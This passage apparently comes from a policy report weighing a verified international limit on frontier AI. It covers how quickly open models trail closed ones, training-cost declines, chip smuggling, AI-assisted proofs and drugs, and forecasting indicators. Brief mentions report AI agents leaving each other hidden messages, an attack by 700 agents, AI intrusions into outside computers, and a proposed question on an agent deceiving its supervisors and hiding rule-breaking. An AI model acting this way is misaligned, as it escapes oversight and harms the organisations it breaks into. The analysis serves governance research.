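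The record supports optimists about the institutes' skill and pessimists about their authority. Governments built real expertise in under three years. AISI was testing unreleased models within months of being set up, and by 2026 it was finding behaviour that its own staff had not expected. But all this access is voluntary, and the American body was given a new purpose soon after the country's president changed. This should make people more confident that an international agency could find good testers, but less confident that governments would let them work without interference.

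One reason to discount the American example is that no single president could rename an international agency or fire its director. But the agency's largest members could still withhold funding or their companies' cooperation. The unanimity rule in MIRI's newer draft would prevent one government from changing the agency on its own, but it would also let either the United States or China stop it from acting.

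The good behaviour of institutes so far is weak evidence that a global authority would not abuse its power, because the institutes have had almost no power to abuse. The American case does contain a warning. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon, according to Financial Express. CAISI belongs to the same department. It may have had nothing to do with the decision, but a company that has seen the department act against a competitor may find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" CAISI test.

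The European Commission could provide much better evidence, because it has powers it could misuse. It would be reassuring if the Commission treated European and American developers alike for several years, kept their secrets, and obeyed a court that overruled it. It would be alarming if the Commission held up an American model over a fault it had overlooked in a French one, or began using safety evaluations to police political opinions, which is close to what McBride and Thierer fear. A single leak of model weights would also seriously weaken the case for a global agency, even if nobody had acted in bad faith, because that agency would hold copies from every country.

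## Measuring the spread of frontier capabilities

The institutes can do their work because only a few companies build models as capable as the ones the institutes most want to test. A limit on frontier AI also depends on there being few developers, because a treaty can cover two governments and a dozen companies but not ten thousand groups. The faster a capability spreads from its first developers to others (diffusion), the sooner the fifth claim behind a verified limit, that few actors can reach the dangerous level, stops being true.

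A group that wants a frontier capability can copy a finished model, train an equally good one for less money, or get enough chips to repeat what the leaders did. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why copying is hard to undo. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the top open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips.

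### How far open models trail

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the time these models take to match closed ones is a rough measure of how fast capabilities become available to everyone. Using a capability score that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. For the first five months of 2026, it found a lag of four months. The gap in scores grew only from about 7 points to 8, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, so the change may be noise.

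For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This method favors open models, because one that is probably slightly worse can count as having caught up. If the open model had to have the higher score, the lag would be six months. Developers may also tune open models to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones.

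Epoch's data also show how many companies have reached a given level. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. By the end of May 2026, at least five other companies had released a model with a higher score. Two of them were Chinese, and anyone could download one of their models, Kimi K2.6. These scores are uncertain by several points, but they suggest that a level one company had reached became available to everyone in about eight months.

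AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models with older closed ones on hacking. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a long simulated attack, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate October 2026 measurement that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. The tests differ, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

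AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. At a lag of four to seven months, open models should have matched those jumps between August and November. Running the same tasks on the newest open models would therefore be a good test of whether the lag is stable.

A lag of half a year is very short for diplomacy. If governments reacted to a dangerous closed model as quickly as they reacted to the ozone hole, an equally dangerous open model would have been available for nearly two years before they signed anything. For hacking, the lag at least gives defenders time to fix their systems using better closed models. But an open model can do harm without being at the frontier. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users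 had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

The lag also depends on whether companies keep publishing their weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how Meta argued for open models in 2024 and later backed away from them, while Baidu moved the other way after DeepSeek's success. An agreement could ask companies not to publish models above a certain level. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

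### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers call the fall in the compute needed for a given capability algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) starts from an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on. It then lets each unit of size count for more every year:

effective size = actual size × e^(*g*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

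Here *Y* is the year, *Y*₀ is a reference year and *g* is the rate of improvement. A similar equation applies to text. Data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023 implied that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, which is usually rounded to a threefold fall each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

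That estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used benchmark scores and found rates higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year. For each of a series of benchmark scores, it finds the models that reached the score with the least compute between 2023 and 2025 and measures how fast that compute fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models used about a tenth of the compute of a Qwen2.5 model released 7.5 months earlier and still beat it, a rate of about 40 times a year.

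The average of 60 is less credible than the median of 16. It relies on subjective weights, and one of the scores gave an absurd 30,000-fold fall per year. If the first model to reach a score used compute wastefully, the next one looks like a breakthrough. Leaving out two models that a critic had called wasteful lowers the average to 44 but keeps the median at 16. Newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks, which would make even 16 too high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the estimates and gives a guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

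If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the cost of a training run falls a hundredfold in log 100 / log *r* years. The table applies this to a run that costs $1 billion today.

| Yearly fall in compute | Years until it costs $10 million | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 2.5 |
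| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Cheaper chips would shorten these times. But the table covers only the final run, and developers typically use much more compute on earlier experiments, so a group with exactly $10 million could not simply repeat a $10 million run. The middle column also shows how long a safety margin would last. If a treaty set its ceiling at a hundredth of the compute that a dangerous model needs, the margin would be gone in 4.2 years at the slowest rate and 1.7 years at 16-fold a year.

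A prediction in MIRI's post helps to choose between the rates. In September 2025, the model that needed the least compute to score 65 on a leading benchmark index had used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The post predicted that a year later the lowest figure would be about 1.9 × 10²³, well below the ceiling in MIRI's own draft treaty. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 a year, the figure would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴, still above the ceiling. The deadline has passed, so anyone with good compute estimates can check the prediction.

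### Would the pace hold if the frontier stopped?

All of these rates come from years in which the leading companies kept improving their models and followers learned from those models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) this way. About 4 billion can be enough to pass on a model's reasoning skills, but very small copies lose much of the original's ability. When DeepSeek transferred its R1 model's skills to smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a maths competition test and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%, compared with 79.8% for R1. Epoch thinks imitation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

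If frontier development halted, followers could still imitate the best existing models, so they would probably catch up with them almost as fast as before. After that, they would have no stronger model to imitate. A halt should therefore slow progress towards new capabilities much more than it slows the spread of existing ones.

Progress may also depend on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to this change. If that is right, much of the measured progress came from using a good design on ever larger computers, and a compute cap would end such gains. But the paper extrapolates its results to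 runs about 100,000 times larger than its largest experiments. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data, and a cap would not stop that.

A cap would also give every laboratory a strong reason to look for more efficient methods. Progress would probably slow but not stop. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, the bottom of Epoch's range, a hundredfold safety margin would last only 6.6 years. Barnett therefore expects that governments would need research restrictions like those in MIRI's draft treaty for any halt longer than a few months.

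### Getting the chips

Chips spread more slowly than files, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Google controls more of it than anyone else, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But for a treaty, the number of chips outside those data centres matters as well as their share. One per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures is about 200,000, twice Barnett's upper figure for the number needed to train a frontier model.

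Chinese companies are short of compute, which is the aim of American export controls. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch, though part of that difference may be due to how much money each company had. The gap in capability has stayed at a matter of months. The controls may have stopped Chinese companies from catching up, or they may have made little difference because imitation and efficient methods compensated. Epoch expects the gap to narrow little in the next two or three years but is less sure after that, when China may make better chips of its own.

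The rule on rented chips that Washington issued before the Shenzhen summit offers a better test. If limited access to chips is what holds Chinese developers back, those that relied on rented chips should fall further behind in 2027 than those with their own data centres.

Effective controls would not necessarily strengthen the case for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart note that if controls and very strong security around model weights preserved the American lead, the United States could govern frontier AI through domestic law, at least for a while. Doing so would require a much longer lead than the few months Epoch and AISI measure.

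**Smuggling.** Smuggled chips leave no formal records, so they are missing from the lists that inspectors would start with. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. A rise in reported arrests could mean more smuggling or better policing, so the price of banned chips inside China would be better evidence of the scale of the problem. If smugglers could supply plenty of chips, buyers there would pay only slightly more than buyers elsewhere.

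**Training across many sites.** In decentralised training, separate groups of chips each work on part of a training run and exchange results only occasionally, so they don't have to be in one building. One of the small clusters that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored would take about two years to reach the treaty's limit on training compute, but a hundred of them working together with no loss of efficiency would take about a week. In practice, some efficiency would be lost and the run would take longer, but frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods. Inspectors could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might evade detection by the providers.

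### Futile or urgent?

Someone who expects fast diffusion can conclude that limits are futile. If a dangerous capability costs only $10 million two years after it first appears, a cap on a few companies is expensive and delays its spread only briefly. The money would be better spent on defences, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

Barnett concludes that governments should act soon. He thinks further algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, and a wide spread of chips would be difficult to reverse. Governments can't see the point of no return coming, so he wants them to prepare early. This is a good argument for the measures he proposes, such as tracking chips and renting computing power to small customers instead of selling them hardware. These measures would be much less disruptive than a halt, and they would be useful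 even if governments never imposed one. His argument is weaker as a case for a cap today, because someone could say in any year that the point of no return might be close.

The two readings differ most on whether followers would keep advancing without the leaders. If followers depend on the leaders' models and methods, restraining a few companies would slow everyone, and an early limit could work. If they don't, a cap that covered only the leaders would let followers catch up and then pass them.

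If leading companies published less about their methods and kept their best models to themselves, researchers could test whether followers depend on leaders. They should measure how fast the followers' own scores rise rather than how far they lag, because a company that hides its best model makes its followers look closer than they are. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that followers depend on leaders. She might expect a 70% chance that followers' progress slows by a third or more within a year of the leaders' change if they do depend on them, and a 20% chance if they don't. A slowdown of that size would raise her probability that they depend on leaders to 78%, and the absence of one would lower it to 27%. She would have to check that new chip controls hadn't started at the same time, since they could cause the same slowdown.

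Other results would more directly support the view that a limit would be futile. A small team might match a recent frontier model on private tests for under $10 million, without using any other model's answers, or a group might train a frontier model on small clusters in several countries. Either result would show that covering only the largest companies and data centres was no longer enough. If several such attempts failed despite good funding, supporters of an early limit could be more confident that there was still time for it to work.

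## Counting the gains that restraint would delay

Even a limit that covered every developer might delay the new medicines, scientific results and economic growth that stronger AI could bring. The last of the six claims behind a verified limit is that the world could tolerate this delay. A halt on stronger models would leave most of what AI has already achieved in place, though people often cite those achievements to dispute the claim.

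### What a halt takes away

Under a cap on training, hospitals, programmers and mathematicians could keep using existing models and would probably find new uses for them for years. The loss from restraint is therefore what the next models would have added. OpenAI argues for building smarter AI partly because AI is already speeding up discovery, helping people find treatments and strengthening cyber defence. Those are good reasons to keep today's models running, but they support building stronger ones only if stronger ones would do these things much better.

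The boundary between existing and future benefits is slightly unclear. A cap on training would still let a company release a model it had already trained, while a ban on new releases would not. MIRI's draft treaty also restricts further training of existing models, so some of them might gradually go out of date.

A pause also delays most benefits rather than destroying them. Suppose the next models would bring a benefit worth 100 a year. If it starts two years late, the world loses 200 and then receives 100 a year. If the benefit would have grown by 100 every year until it levelled off at 1,000, the world loses 2,000 from the same delay, because it stays two years behind until the delayed benefit also reaches 1,000. In both cases, the loss is the length of the delay multiplied by the level at which the benefit levels off.

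The loss is worse if people die while they wait. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, a two-year delay means 20,000 more deaths, which later benefits cannot reverse. The loss is also worse for a country that pauses while a rival carries on and takes the lead, which is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause. Patients everywhere might still get the rival's drugs, though. The loss would keep growing if governments could not agree to end the pause.

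These numbers need to be weighed against the danger. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100,000 on the same scale, a pause that loses 2,000 is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. The median sceptic in the FRI study put the entire risk at 0.12%, so by that estimate no pause could lower it enough. The median concerned participant put it at 20%, so a pause would only have to remove more than a tenth of the risk. Many people would count extinction as far worse than a loss of 100,000, which would lower the threshold for both.

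### Mathematics

Some of the most striking gains of 2026 were in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written largely by a model it had not released. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly 9% of them. The paper very roughly estimates that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

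About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London read thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

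A Lean check also covers only what is in the code. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes this and a later claim about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics. OpenAI has shared that 1,147-page proof only with a committee of five physicists, so outsiders should give the claim little weight for now.

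The checking is much further along for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the spacing of prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independently written programs had accepted the proof, and two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement and not an easier one. Alpöge announced the proof the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, which may look suspicious, but the timing has no effect on whether a proof passes these checks.

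Mathematicians have verified the proof far better than they understand it so far. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reduces the argument to thirteen statements without proving any of them outright. On 25 November Anthropic staff posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed his checks. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026).

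If these proofs had come two years later, most people would have lost little. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of OpenAI's partial result on the hypothesis as "none", because fast methods already exist for the calculations it would improve. Mathematicians would have lost more. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), one number theorist said that an OpenAI proof had spared him several technical difficulties, although he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

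A two-year halt on AI might not have delayed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the full two years. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If his proof is right, the halt would have delayed the result only slightly.

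It is also unclear how many of the year's results needed the newest models. Alpöge's announcement did not name the version of Claude he used. In August, OpenAI said its then-unreleased model Astra had produced ten results on long-standing problems (Harvey, 2026, *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*). If a model already available to the public could reproduce those ten results, they would not count against a limit on stronger models.

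### Biology and medicine

In September Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, and one noticed an unusual pattern in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic thinks an expert would have needed weeks or months for the same search. Nobody yet knows what the system does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota calls the results very interesting but says they do not demonstrate gene editing.

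Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had already studied these enzymes for four years and had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and knew of no published work on the system, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Rodríguez Mestre's group has not published its findings, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right. If Rodríguez Mestre is right, this case provides almost no evidence that restraint would delay biology, because people had found the system without the newest model.

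Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has better evidence behind it. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, those who took 60 mg a day gained an average of 98.4 ml of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.3 ml, as Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports. The trial was small and short, but a larger one, with a target of 320 patients and a year of treatment, began in September. Its lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years under favourable conditions, according to Insilico Medicine (2026).

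US regulators had not approved any AI-discovered drug by October, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest candidate, zasocitinib, should receive a decision in early 2027, but its inventors also relied on physics simulations, so people dispute how much credit AI deserves. Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug company, has raised at least $7.7 billion without testing a drug in people, as BioSpace reports in *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. This funding reflects what investors expect from AI, so it should not be counted as a benefit yet.

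The drug rentosertib is poor evidence that medicine needs stronger frontier models. US regulators had already given it a special status in February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out, so neither GPT-4 nor any later model can have invented it. But if a drug did need a next-generation model, a two-year pause would postpone its approval by two years, however long the trials took. The pause would matter less if drug companies already had more promising molecules than they could afford to test.

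### The economy

Programmers adopted AI early, and their experience shows that a large gain at one stage of work can shrink before it reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

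Companies report a similar pattern. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that, on the same Census Bureau question, only 22% of American firms were using AI, up from 18% eight months earlier.

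One explanation is that firms haven't yet reorganised their work around the models they have, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. If so, much of the economic gain is still to come from existing AI, and a pause would delay relatively little of it. Another explanation is that today's models make too many mistakes for firms to profit from them, in which case firms might need stronger models. The flat 37% fits both explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher could follow firms that kept the same model for two years. If their profits kept rising, better use of that model would explain the increase.

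The table separates what companies claim from what others have found. The last column is a judgement about what each case shows.

| Case | Company's claim | Independent findings | Does it show a need for stronger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's manuscripts | 63% of 372 problems fully solved | Some errors, many results still unchecked | Partly, since an unreleased model wrote them |
| Riemann hypothesis | A correct proof, found with Claude | Correct, according to several machine checks | Unclear, without the model's version |
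| Enzyme system | Possibly a new way to edit genes | Function unknown, originality disputed | No |
| Rentosertib | A promising lung treatment | One small trial in a peer-reviewed journal | No |
| Business use | AI is enabling new businesses | Much more coding, fewer extra releases, flat share with profit effects | Unclear |

### What would change the estimate

Restraint would appear to delay much larger gains if a treatment succeeded in a large trial and researchers could show that only a frontier model could have found it. They could test this by giving the same task to models one or two generations older. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that the main medical gains of the next decade depend on models stronger than today's. She might give the older models an 80% chance of failing if the gains do depend on stronger models, and a 30% chance if they don't. A failure would then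 raise her estimate to 64%, and a success would lower it to 16%.

Restraint would seem to delay fewer gains if most new gains came from wider use of existing models. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley quoted by Common Dreams, wants companies to stop training new frontier models while society adapts to the technology it already has. His proposal is much more attractive if that technology can still yield years of new benefits.

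Large scientific gains also suggest greater danger, since a system that can solve problems experts couldn't solve for generations may be better at hacking or deceiving people. Yudkowsky compared the Riemann proof to a company announcing that it had made "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium". Understanding AI replies that the ability may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding. If so, the proof is weak evidence both that AI is dangerous and that the next models would transform medicine.

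If a result led the reader in the earlier example to double her estimate of the benefits, she would put the loss from a two-year pause at 4,000 instead of 2,000. If the same result also persuaded her that the pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points instead of 2, she would be exactly as undecided as before. A result can change her decision only if it affects one estimate more than the other. A program that could design a cure and do nothing else would raise the benefits without raising the danger, but it might need so little compute that a cap wouldn't stop it.

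## Keeping a list of indicators and forecasting questions

Dozens of future events could bear on each of the six claims behind a verified limit, and nobody can follow them all. A reader who relies on memory will also tend to remember the events that suited her. A short written list of indicators, meaning measurable quantities or events that bear on a disputed claim, helps with both problems. She can set one up in an afternoon:

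1. Choose one or two indicators for each claim.
2. For each, fix the threshold, the source that will settle the answer and a second source in case the first disappears.
3. Write down the likelihood ratios for a yes and for a no, with the probabilities behind them.
4. Set review dates.
5. Log every change of view with its reason.

Three dates would be natural times to review the list. The companies that signed the White House accord promised minimum standards by 31 January 2027. Cotra's forecast about hidden agents runs until about the end of February, and Amodei's warning about a botnet runs until about September.

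Each log entry should include the date, a neutral description of the event, the ratio she wrote down beforehand, her estimate before and after, and a sentence of explanation. She should also log the reviews at which nothing happened. If she departs from her ratio, perhaps because the event came about in a way she had not imagined, she should note that in the entry.

### Which questions are worth asking

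To find forecasting questions that were informative and not just interesting, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event that would change that estimate if it happened by, say, 2030, and a later event that would change it again. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches into yes and no at each event and ends in a revised estimate of the risk.

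The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions and screened them with one-minute forecasts. Eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the final 13 questions, estimating how likely a yes was and how it would change their estimate of the risk.

A question's rank depends on how likely forecasters think the event is and how much it would change their estimate of the risk of extinction. The superforecasters gave a 43% chance that an AI would pass a well-known test of imitating a human by 2030, but a pass would hardly have changed their estimates, so the question scored badly. They gave only a 6% chance that AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and that the world's response would fail to reduce the risk, but this question scored best because such an outcome would have multiplied their estimates by 23 on average.

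The score is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. For a probability *p*, the uncertainty is:

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

It is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest at 50%. If *q* is the chance of a yes, then:

score = 1 − [*q* × H(after a yes) + (1 − *q*) × H(after a no)] / H(now)

One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. The forecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet, housing or jobs, and would have raised the extinction estimate to 10% if that happened. The question scores 25% by this formula, which is very high for such an unlikely event.

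That answer also shows how fragile the rankings are. The question came first among those for 2030 with an average score of 3.55%, but without that answer the average would have been about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying heavily on the rankings for this reason. Their comparison with existing questions is somewhat stronger. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

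The same formula works for a claim about treaties. The woman in the earlier example thought there was a 30% chance that inspectors could detect a forbidden training run. On her numbers, asking whether inspectors find the hidden run in a trial scores 12%, while asking whether the organisers announce a success scores about 1%, so she should put only the first question on her list.

She can't simply copy the extinction study's best questions, though, because they were chosen for a different purpose. A million deaths would be strong evidence of danger but almost no evidence about whether China would reciprocate. She could borrow the structure of someone else's list and fill in her own probabilities, as *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests. A sceptic who did this with a supporter's list would soon find out which indicators the two of them disagree about.

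### Forecasts that already exist

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events, has several questions about an agreement between the United States and China. The table gives the most recent figures found for each wording.

| Event | Date of forecast | Probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | June 2026 | 9% | 144 |
| They are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030 | August 2025 | 17% | About 22 |
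| They sign such a treaty before 2030 | January 2025 | 35% | 19 |

The first row is the most useful because it is about a limit and has the most forecasters. But its Metaculus forecast predates the attack on Hugging Face and the summits in Washington and Shenzhen, so readers should check the current forecast before relying on it.

The other two rows differ mainly in what the countries must do. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires both countries to be bound, while Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires only signatures. Signing is easier, as the United States showed when it signed the comprehensive test ban but didn't ratify it. Still, the 18-point gap between the forecasts is large, and some of it may just reflect who took part, since about 20 people answered each question. The forecast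 for the stricter wording was 20% in October 2024 and barely moved in ten months.

Metaculus also runs conditional pairs, which ask for one probability if something happens and another if it doesn't. In one, 11 people gave an AI treaty between the two countries a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did neither. The condition came true, so Metaculus cancelled the other half of the question. The 5% forecast can't be checked, and every conditional forecast has this weakness. McCaslin and colleagues have put four of their best indicators on Metaculus as conditional pairs with the question about extinction.

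The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a second large source, has closed and is now a read-only archive. It collected about 200,000 forecasts on geopolitics and technology from 3,433 people. Its 298 scored questions are still good models for writing precise ones.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, update faster, but a price can mean very little when few people trade. On 18 November 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance of a senior US-Iran meeting by the end of the year at 22.5%, down 16 points in a week. The Rio Times' *US-Iran Meeting Odds Fall to 22.5%* found no reported cause for the drop and points out that only about $7,800 had changed hands in a day, so a few bets could move the price. A meeting through a mediator would count, even if it produced no agreement, so a yes would be weak evidence of peace. For a market on an AI agreement, the rules and trading volume are worth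 checking before the price.

Bettors may also know things that the public doesn't. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes such trading as rampant. Inside knowledge makes a price more accurate, but an official could also bet that a symbolic phone call to Beijing will happen and then arrange it.

Surveys of informed people are slower but easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concludes that the median forecast on tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. The respondents were not a neutral group, as three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to an extremely bad outcome. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* discusses a contest among 413 forecasters in which scores on a hacking test rose faster than the combined forecast,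 while public attention to AI rose more slowly than forecast. These opposite errors are relevant to anyone who expects alarming capabilities to produce public pressure.

### What incident databases count

A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database. People submit reports, mostly news stories, and editors group those about the same event. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news articles. The monitor separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where harm could have occurred.

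Both are useful for looking up cases but measure danger poorly. They miss anything companies don't disclose. In May 2026, for example, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents were leaving each other messages, which no journalist could have reported. The totals also rise when more people use AI or newspapers cover it more. An attack by 700 agents may count as one incident, the same as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund policy.

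A better indicator would set a threshold of severity. For example, a reader could count only incidents in which an AI system got into an outside organisation's computers without permission, and check each one against a statement from the victim or the developer. The count would still miss secret cases, but a sudden increase in press coverage of chatbots would not change it.

### Six questions to the end of 2027

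Each question below concerns one of the six claims and closes on 31 December 2027.

1. *Danger: will an AI agent deceive its supervisors during ordinary work?* A yes requires a published report, by an evaluator the developer doesn't own, of an episode in 2027 at an AI company. The agent must have had its normal safeguards on, broken an explicit instruction and hidden this from staff. Tests designed to provoke deception don't count. The sources are reports by METR and the British and American institutes. A yes would make misbehaviour harder to blame on badly isolated tests. A no would be only mildly reassuring, because outsiders seldom get to look.

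2. *Detection: will inspectors pass a verification trial across a border?* Inspectors from one country must check at least 100 AI chips in another while an independent team tries to hide at least ten training runs. They pass if they find at least 80% of the runs and publish their false alarms. The source is a report that both the inspectors and the attackers have signed. A yes would be strong evidence that known sites can be policed. A no would show little, since there may not be time to arrange a trial.

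3. *Reciprocity: will Washington and Beijing both confirm that they have used the incident channel?* Each government must say on the record that it used the channel for a specific event in which an AI system affected computers outside its developer's control. Test calls don't count. The sources are the websites of the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry. A yes would show that the channel survived contact with a real problem, though honesty about accidents is a long way from accepting a cap. A no could mean distrust, secrecy or a quiet year.

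4. *A sound body: will the European Commission use its powers evenly?* It must have formally demanded access to at least one American and one European developer's model under the AI Act, and no court, company or regulator may have confirmed a leak of the weights. The sources are the Commission's published decisions and court records. A yes would be modest evidence that an authority with compulsory powers can behave well. A no would be worse if it came from a leak than if the Commission had simply been slow, so the log should say which.

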